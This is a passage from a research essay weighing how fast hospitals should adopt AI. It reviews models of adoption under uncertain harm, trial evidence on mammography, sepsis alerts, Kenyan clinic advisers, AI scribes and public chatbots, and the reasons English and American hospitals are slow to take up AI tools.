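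Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 quiet years. The best approach is therefore to start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and expand as confidence grows. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology can do more damage and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Where the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record, while letting other sectors use it.

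They assume that the danger becomes clear with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends on this assumption. If some harms appear only in real use, waiting does not reveal them. If users can also go back to the old technology, it may be best to adopt quickly, find out whether the harm is real, and stop if it is.

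In the earlier example, a diagnostic tool either prevents 100 deaths a year or has a flaw that causes 300, and a trial could find the flaw. Suppose instead that only a year of use would reveal it. A sound tool then prevents 200 deaths over two years, while a flawed one causes 300 in the first year before hospitals withdraw it. Releasing the tool is better than never using it if the chance of a flaw is below 40%. When a trial was possible, the limit was 25%.

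Gans's result is not reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. It also doesn't justify skipping trials in medicine. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and other medical treatments, and a hospital can test an X-ray tool on old images without risk to patients. Testing in advance is less informative when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, for example if doctors gradually stop checking what the software has marked.

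### Delaying development and delaying adoption

In 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Gans quotes the letter's statement that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", but still describes the letter as advocating a pause on adoption. A hospital could have kept installing existing X-ray software during such a pause, because running it didn't require anyone to train a more powerful model.

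Bostrom's case for speed therefore has little bearing on hospitals. The 170,000 daily deaths result from not having a technology that could cure ageing. When a committee takes six months to approve an X-ray tool, the harm is limited to the patients the tool would have helped in that time. The case for stopping superintelligence doesn't apply to hospitals either. Someone who thinks that the next generation of AI could kill everyone can still want hospitals to use the tools they already have, since putting one into a radiology department doesn't make the next generation more powerful. At most, buying from a company that also develops frontier models gives that company a little more money.

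A hospital can also withdraw a flawed tool. This cannot reverse any deaths the flaw caused, but it can protect future patients, and other hospitals can learn from the failure.

An institution can easily stop using AI only if its old way of working still exists. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may find it impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice can return to human readings on the day it finds a fault. A benefits office that plans to dismiss its caseworkers needs stronger evidence before it adopts AI, because going back would require hiring and training new ones.

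## What trials show patients gain or lose from medical AI

Waiting for a medical AI tool harms patients only if the tool would have helped them, and a high score on stored images or exam questions doesn't prove that it would. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign the tool at random so that the groups should otherwise be similar. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other things at a hospital change too, and tests on written cases are weaker still because they don't involve real care. According to the journal editorial *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, few medical AI models reach a randomised trial, and even fewer show a meaningful benefit in one.

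*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each image, and helped them detect cancers.

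Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. That matters because many programmes are short of radiologists (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

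The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. That is about 82 cancers against 93 in a trial of this size, and chance could easily explain the difference. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard.

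The rise in the share of cancers found may overstate the benefit to patients, because that share counts every cancer found at screening as a success. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one (overdiagnosis) exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 or so extra cancers per 1,000 would have been found later or not at all. If AI finds cancers earlier, women screened with it should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

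Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, a sign of real benefit according to the position paper. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

To show that AI saves lives, researchers would have to follow women screened with and without it for many years and count deaths from breast cancer. Even to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual formula. Screening services will probably have to decide whether to use AI without knowing whether it reduces deaths.

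### The sepsis alert in San Diego

COMPOSER, a model used in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego, reads patients' records as staff update them and alerts a nurse when it predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 705 days before the alert was introduced with the first 145 days after. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital after the launch, compared with a statistical forecast of 11.4%, a 17% reduction equal to an estimated 22 fewer deaths in five months.

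The size of the fall depends heavily on the forecast. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the actual drop was 0.8 percentage points, or about nine lives. The rest of the fall comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The forecast adjusted for factors such as how ill the patients were, so it may be right, but both departments had the alert, so there was none without it to compare against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

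Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, in which patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses responded that they would notify a doctor immediately. But nurses may have reacted fastest to patients who looked sickest, and those patients might have got antibiotics quickly anyway. The launch may also have made staff more alert to sepsis for a few months. The study did not count harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

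Boussina and colleagues accept that their design can't establish cause. They cite a randomised trial of a different sepsis algorithm that also found fewer deaths, but it had only 142 patients. Results from one sepsis tool don't carry over to another, as the failures of Epic's tool show.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that the officer has to read before continuing.

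*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool, 39,849 visits in all. Independent doctors who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model behind the tool.

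A later randomised trial ran from April to July 2025, and its results were published in mid-2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who together saw almost 10,000 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes deaths and symptoms that don't clear up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

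These raw figures slightly favour going without AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. A co-author told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

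Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, and more often judged its diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Part of that improvement may come from fuller notes, since the tool prompts officers to record more. Correct use of antibiotics and diagnosis of high blood pressure, which reflect actual care more directly, did not improve measurably.

The officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. The tool might therefore help patients more if officers trusted it more, but they would also have to recognize the unsafe or inappropriate warnings.

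Two weeks may be too short to detect some benefits. One officer told NPR that the tool had prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. The baby might well have got over the cold within two weeks without anybody finding the defect. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

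### AI note-taking

Several randomised trials have tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, but they mostly measure how it affects doctors. The time savings are real but small. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors got one of two products or carried on as usual. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group with Nabla and hardly changed with Microsoft's DAX. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* gives the reduction as 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds without AI. Doctors used the software in about a third of visits, so regular users may have saved more.

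A trial in Wisconsin found larger effects. Its 66 clinicians got the software in random order over 24 weeks. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports 20% less burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. Afshar and Baumann (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the reduction in after-hours work drops to about 11 minutes and is no longer statistically significant once they exclude the most extreme 3% of observations. The saving on notes barely changes when they remove outliers.

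Other studies also found little change in evening work. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke University tried two products in turn. Burnout fell with both, but after-hours work was largely unchanged. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger comparison, without random assignment, in which clinicians at five American institutions saved 16 minutes of documentation a day and saw one extra patient every two weeks. The study's senior author doubts that such modest savings can fully explain the fall in burnout reported in other studies.

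Perhaps doctors find talking to a patient less tiring when they don't have to type, even if they finish at the same time. But burnout scores come from surveys, and the participants knew they had the new software. The Wisconsin trial also accepted only clinicians willing to use it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence as limited and finds that a new study could plausibly show no effect on burnout.

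The results for AI note-taking also depend on what it is compared with. In one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes when they used AI and 1.8 minutes when they had a human note-taker, according to a study summarised in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". None of these trials measured whether patients became healthier.

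### Chatbots that advise the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no clinician to catch its mistakes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

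When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

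Much of the chatbots' knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

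The models in this experiment, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, and participants imagined an illness instead of having one. Better chatbots may ask better questions. But neither exam scores nor tests with an AI simulating the patient predicted how well people would do with a chatbot, so a developer can't establish that a new model has solved the problem without testing it with people.

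OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had underrated 52% of emergencies, recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

That figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service made no such errors. Including those answers would lower the rate to 17%. The service seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to miss some in which the patient is getting worse but doesn't yet look critically ill.

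*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test made the chatbot pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that real users give less complete information than the test did. The format also poorly explains another of their findings. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers to a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

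In a July 2026 test reported in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) let newer models answer freely. They asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of the emergencies (four of 50), Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These results are better than the 52%, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

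None of these tests shows how many people come to harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found studies in which AI underestimated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2% of cases, but none reported serious harm caused by it. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group, which had no chatbot, also tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. To measure the harm, researchers would need to track what patients did after getting the advice and what happened to them.

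### Skills that fade with use

AI can also affect patients by changing their doctors' skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that doctors used to this help detected fewer growths when they worked without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to worry about lost skills in Kenya too.

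The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it does little harm while the AI is available and works well, but it becomes a problem when the software fails or the supplier goes bankrupt, as happened to one English hospital trust with its X-ray tool. It would also make monitoring harder, because doctors whose own skills have weakened are less likely to notice what the software misses.

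Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI and track their detection rates. Patients examined this way might lose some of the benefit of AI, so a hospital would have to decide how much practice is enough.

### Where waiting has a cost

The table sorts the uses by the losses that delay has been shown to cause. These losses need not be deaths, and so far no large randomised trial has shown that any of these tools prevents deaths.

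| Use | Cost of waiting | What patients or staff go without |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported mammography | Measured | About 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and less reading for radiologists |
| AI note-taking | Measured, mainly for staff | Some minutes a day and probably some relief from burnout |
| AI in colonoscopy | Probable, with a possible later loss | Better detection now, perhaps at the price of weaker unaided skills |
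| Sepsis alerts | Possible | Perhaps many lives, if the San Diego result holds elsewhere |
| AI advisers for clinicians | Possible | Up to 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients in Kenya, or no benefit at all |
| Chatbots that judge urgency for the public | None shown | No measured improvement in people's decisions |

If the Swedish result held elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers annually with AI. Some of these would be overdiagnoses, but a programme short of radiologists would have a strong reason to use AI even if the extra detections saved no lives.

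Hospitals and clinics can test whether sepsis alerts and advisers like Penda's help patients while they roll them out. Few organisations can install a tool everywhere on the same day, so some sites have to wait anyway. If organisations choose the order at random, they can compare the sites that have the tool with those still waiting, and the trial need not delay the tool for anyone.

If a health service had made GPT-4o its patients' first point of contact, it would have had no evidence that patients made better decisions with it than with a web search. Waiting was wise in that case, though it didn't stop people from asking chatbots on their own. Waiting may not be wise with newer models, and a trial like the Oxford one, but with patients who are actually ill, could show whether it is.

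## Why hospitals take up AI slowly

Hospitals often need more than a year to start using an AI tool, even when they want it and have the money. The best-documented case is the English programme for chest diagnostics, which mostly bought X-ray software. NHS England launched the programme in summer 2023 with £21 million for 12 regional networks, covering 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts. It expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December.

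The first hospitals started in the spring of 2024. Twenty-four trusts were using the tools that November, 43 by June 2025 and 64 by July 2026. The programme has 64 trusts in total, according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*, so the last of them seem to have started by July 2026, up to two and a half years behind plan.

### Where the time went

Ramsay and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents from ten of the networks. They followed three networks closely.

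| Network | Contract signed | Months behind plan at signing | First use on patients | Months from contract to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 6 |
| 2 | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 2 |
| 3 | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |

The plan allowed about one month between contract and first use. By the time their first hospitals started, the three networks were a combined 29 months behind schedule, and 20 of those months came before any contract was signed. Hospitals do most of their safety and data approvals after signing, so these approvals can't explain most of the delay to first use. They may explain more of the delay at later hospitals, since some in the first two networks didn't start until December 2024.

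The networks had trouble with the purchase before they signed contracts. Every network heard from companies that had lost the bidding. Some only wanted feedback for their next bid, but others disputed the decision, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Several network representatives had never dealt with this before. The bids were also hard to judge, because suppliers sent large amounts of technical documentation and did little to adapt their plans to the computer systems the network had described.

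Networks then found that they had no authority to sign for their trusts. In some networks, one trust led and the others agreed to adopt its contract, while in others each trust did its own contracting. This delayed preparations by several weeks.

After contracts were signed, engineers had to connect the software to each trust's image and record systems. One network had already moved its hospitals to the same systems, so it could do much of this work just once. Another used the programme to make the same move, which delayed the AI but may make the next tool easier to install.

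People who already had other jobs did most of this work, and the preparations coincided with a busy winter. Trusts with a dedicated project manager moved faster. In other trusts, radiologists and IT staff had to arrange the meetings and get the signatures themselves. The evaluators told the Nuffield Trust that inexperience with running such a complex project delayed the launch in some trusts.

Many trusts would not or could not process data and safety forms that did not follow their own template, so a network could not submit the same documents to every trust. Finished applications sometimes had to wait for the next committee meeting. At one trust, the clinical safety officer instead joined a project meeting and went through the list of hazards there, which sped up approval without weakening the check.

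Finally, NHS England would not release the money without figures on how each service had performed before the AI arrived. Seven networks struggled to provide them quickly because the data was in separate systems that many trusts could not link automatically.

### How much of it was safety work

The clinical safety approvals and much of the staff training were everyday safety work. Data protection is a related precaution, though more for patients' privacy than for their health. The baseline figures were mainly for judging benefits, but a hospital also needs them to notice if a tool makes its service worse. The supplier disputes, the contracts and most of the computer work had little to do with safety.

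Hospitals duplicated part of the approval work. Every hospital has to check how a tool connects to its own systems, who will see the results and whether those people know how to use them. But a hospital that trusted the first hospital's work could reuse its findings on how secure the company's servers are and which abnormalities the software tends to miss.

*Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, by Ramsay and colleagues, lists "extensive governance processes" among the key obstacles, along with differences in imaging technology and in data systems. The study did not count the hours spent on repeated approvals, so their share of the delay is unknown. Its findings give some support to the complaint that hospitals are too cautious, but only as a criticism of how they organise their checks.

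### One tool, five hospitals

A smaller study, *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025), shows the duplication in more detail. It describes how five NHS hospitals in England and Wales tried to install the same software, which looks for spinal fractures on CT scans taken for other reasons. Radiologists' reports omit about half of these fractures. A research grant paid for the lead clinicians' time, and a hospital in Oxford that already used the tool shared its paperwork.

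The five hospitals asked for 17 kinds of form between them. Only the data protection assessment was common to all five, and more than half of the 17 were specific to a single hospital.

| Hospital | Forms required | Months to data approval | Months from approval to first patient | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 3 or 4 | 13 | Withdrew | – |
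| E | 6 or 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The hospital with the most forms approved first, and the one with a single form was among the slowest. Five hospitals are too few to establish a pattern, but the delays evidently came from something other than filling in forms. Each hospital had only one contact for data approvals, often with no cover for holidays or sickness. Hospital D spent 12 months corresponding about where clinical service ended and research began. Its staff then raised questions about legal cover and procurement, and the hospital left the project.

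Hospitals that approved the tool quickly were still slow to start using it. Hospitals B and E had approved it by October 2022, but B analysed its first patient in September 2023 and E in November. A and C, which had approved it at least five months after them, followed in December. At E, the IT department took six months to respond to the first request. At B, an outside company ran the radiology systems and would not proceed until it had received £20,000, although the project had budgeted about £6,000 for setting up the server. The system at B then sent more than 100 copies of the same scan to the AI. Engineers spent 12 weeks trying and failing to find the cause, and the supplier wrote a patch that blocked the duplicates.

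If all five hospitals had accepted a single approval, Hospital C might have saved six months and Hospital A eight. Hospitals B and E would have gained almost nothing unless someone had also fixed their computer problems.

Some hospitals also checked less than others. Hospital A's form had no questions about whether the use of patients' data was lawful or how long the data would be kept. Only two of the five hospitals asked for a clinical safety report and a list of hazards as part of this process, although the national standard on clinical risk applies to every hospital that deploys such a system. A common set of forms would reduce the work at hospital B and probably increase it at hospital A.

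Vijjhalwar and colleagues stress that these problems are older than AI and affect other software too. AI makes them worse because hospitals now want to install so many new tools.

### What the English hospitals gained

In March 2026 the evaluators reported on the later phase of the chest programme and found that staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second pair of eyes. Some radiologists had been nervous beforehand, but resistance from them therefore seems to have been a minor obstacle. Costs were lower than just before the tools arrived, and the improvement in patients' health was negligible. Some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the evaluators could not establish why.

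UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports a randomised trial in five trusts, in which moving suspicious X-rays up the queue cut the typical wait for a report from 47 hours to 34 but did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses. Eight of the ten networks had bought their software partly to prioritise X-rays in this way. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against using the software to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by family doctors. The software also marks possible cancers for the radiologist, but the trial did not test this.

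Three months later, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* called the technology "proven" and promised £20 million to bring it to every trust in England by 2029. The announcement said radiologists now analysed scans in four days on average, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases. AI may not be the only reason for the improvement. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) notes that some networks had reorganised their reporting at the same time, and that such changes were already reducing waits before the software was in use.

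So the programme's delay probably harmed patients less than its promoters feared, at least where the software only reordered the queue. A trust that had waited for the trial could have chosen a different use for the software. The government's new timetable is also more realistic. It allows about three years for the remaining trusts, whereas NHS England had allowed about five months for the first half.

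### Buying and using AI in American hospitals

Hospitals in the United States have bought AI quickly. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 93% of health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) deploy AI. But only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing tools before roll-out, according to IHA's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. Both figures come from a survey that UPMC (2026), a large hospital group, helped to produce. The survey covered just over two dozen health system leaders, so one answer could change either figure by up to four percentage points.

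Routine use is much rarer if the definition requires measurable results. Qventus' *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* (2026) reports that only 4% of health systems use AI on a large scale with measurable outcomes. Qventus sells AI to hospitals and so has an interest in reporting a gap it could help close, but its survey of more than 60 technology leaders is larger than UPMC's. The two figures are compatible because a health system with one working X-ray tool counts toward the 93%, but counts toward the 4% only if it uses AI widely and measures the results.

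Doctors have also taken up AI quickly. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI. A doctor who only has AI draft letters would count as a user, so the share who use it to diagnose patients may be smaller.

Individual doctors can adopt AI faster than their hospitals partly because generative tools are easier to start using than predictive ones. A predictive tool such as a sepsis alert needs a live connection to patients' records, which only the hospital can provide. A doctor can open a generative tool such as a chatbot in a web browser and stop using it the next day. Generative tools that act on their own are harder to introduce. Only 3% of health systems have deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, according to *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for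 Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026).

Hospital technology chiefs mostly give practical reasons for going slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026) reports that 74% in the Qventus survey named their dependence on the company that supplies their record system. A hospital that runs on Epic's software may reasonably wait to see whether Epic adds a feature before buying it elsewhere. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that hospitals are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown Health.

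Cost is another reason. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) cites a Google Cloud executive who blames the struggle on unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity. In *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*, an executive at Reid Health told Becker's Hospital Review that the health system's disappointing tools "did not fail", but their benefits seemed too small to justify the work of supporting, connecting and overseeing them.

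Some of the caution does concern safety or security. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio was slow to connect Copilot and ChatGPT to its systems because it first wanted to secure its shared files, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. This was sensible, since those files might contain children's medical records. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that in October 2026, technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems still refused to deploy AI for some uses. These systems do not avoid AI in general, and Mass General Brigham has published research on AI note-taking across five institutions.

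### Why note-taking is easier to adopt

AI note-taking is among the products that hospital technology chiefs praise. One chief told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Are EHR vendors delivering on AI?*, that many such tools were beginning to meet or even exceed expectations. AI note-taking has several advantages over diagnostic software.

Mistakes in AI-drafted notes are easier to catch than mistakes by an X-ray tool, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with what the patient said. A radiologist who disagrees with an X-ray tool may have to wait for another scan to find out which reading was correct. Mistakes in notes can still hurt someone, for example if the software records the wrong dose and the doctor signs the note without reading it.

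Regulation is also lighter, because Britain's device rules do not cover such software. A company can improve and sell its product without a device assessment, though hospitals still have to check how it handles recordings of their patients.

Doctors who use software that reduces their typing benefit from it themselves, often on the same day, so they have a reason to keep using it even if the trials found that it saved only a few minutes. The benefit of an X-ray tool, however, depends on what other people do next. If the hospital has too few CT scanners, a faster X-ray report only means that the patient starts waiting for a CT scan sooner.

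Because note-taking has all these advantages, its popularity can't show which of them matters most. A few other cases suggest that light regulation alone isn't enough to get a tool adopted. Nationwide Children's had to relaunch a service desk chatbot, a use with little clinical risk, because the option to leave the chatbot had failed and the hospital had not put the right procedures in place. Other tools failed because patients ignored them. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors with access to AI note-taking used it in only about a third of visits.

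If adoption depends mainly on a clear gain for the user, developers of diagnostic tools could promote it more by saving radiologists work than by asking for lighter rules. The Swedish screening trial is encouraging because its AI reduced the number of images that needed two readers.

### Who pays and who is liable

Before the English programme began, NHS leaders and AI companies had told the Royal College of Radiologists that money was a major barrier. In *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund*, the college's president welcomed the £21 million for that reason. The fund came to about £320,000 per trust and removed much of this barrier, but the hospitals were still late. The money was probably necessary, since a trust under financial pressure might never have started without it, but it could not settle a contract dispute any faster.

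Weak evidence also makes AI harder to fund. When NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, reviewed chest X-ray software in 2023, it found too little data to recommend general use. It advised hospitals to pay for the software with money from companies, research grants or other sources outside the core NHS budget, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*. This can keep a good product out of use, because hospitals won't buy it without evidence from routine use and nobody can collect that evidence until hospitals use it. NHS England's fund was one way around this problem. Hospitals could also join a randomised trial, which would have answered the question about cancer diagnosis sooner.

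American hospitals have a different problem, which is how they are paid. Shah argued in 2024 that the way American health care pays for AI encourages uses that raise the total cost. A hospital can earn income from a tool that finds more patients to treat, but may lose money on one that prevents a visit. Slow uptake of tools that prevent visits would then be due to lost income rather than safety.

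Liability worries both doctors and managers. In the English networks, senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a patient's condition went undetected, and did not get an answer in the training. Under the rules for using the tools, the human reader's judgement overrides the AI's. That may reassure patients, but it leaves the radiologist exposed to liability. If the radiologist dismisses a shadow that the software marked, and it turns out to be cancer, there may be a record of the disagreement that the patient's lawyer could find.

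Two of the five hospitals in the spinal fracture project raised questions about legal cover. Hospital E's project team settled the matter by registering the study with NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service. At hospital D, legal cover was among the last questions raised before the hospital withdrew. The other three hospitals installed the same tool without raising the issue, so whether it came up depended partly on who was involved. A standard national answer would probably have helped hospital D more than any improvement to the software.

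### Whether different rules would speed things up

Looser regulation of medical devices would have done little to speed up the English programme. Suppliers had to show that they complied with MHRA rules, data protection law and a cybersecurity standard before they could bid. The national checks were therefore complete before the disputes, contracts and local approvals began.

By April 2026, the FDA had approved more than 1,200 devices that use AI, nearly 80% of them for radiology, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*. That count doesn't measure how many are in daily use, but it suggests that American radiologists have many approved products to choose from.

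The American government has nevertheless focused on loosening rules. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians and said it would not enforce its device rules against some tools that recommend a single course of action. A few weeks earlier, the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed dropping a requirement that makers of certified record systems tell hospitals how their AI tools were built and tested.

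The FDA's change could bring some products to market sooner, especially from small companies that can't afford a long review. But it doesn't make a tool cheaper to run or easier to connect, which are the problems hospital technology chiefs describe. The health department's proposal could even slow careful hospitals, which would have to find out for themselves what suppliers no longer had to tell them. Fewer than half of the health systems in the UPMC survey had a dedicated platform for finding this out. A less careful hospital might buy faster and discover a tool's faults while using it, as buyers of Epic's sepsis tool did.

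Clearer rules look more promising, particularly in Britain. The MHRA's commission on AI has recommended that the parties involved share responsibility, which could help with liability if it leads to a definite rule on who pays when a tool and a doctor are both wrong. But the commission advises the medical device regulator, and much of the delay arises inside hospitals.

Guidance alone may not be enough. The NHS already had a national template for data protection assessments when the five hospitals wrote or adapted their own. NHS England could require hospitals to accept the template and one another's answers about the supplier. Each hospital would still check what is specific to its own patients, staff and computers. Other hospitals would rely on any mistake in the first assessment, so it would need to be better than some of those it replaced. Patients would also see little benefit unless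 hospitals had enough IT staff to install the AI.

### Fear of catastrophic AI

English hospital staff worried about missed diagnoses, accountability, lawsuits and losing their jobs. American technology chiefs report obstacles related to money, suppliers, security and results. Neither Ramsay and colleagues nor Vijjhalwar and colleagues name fear of catastrophic AI as a cause of delay.

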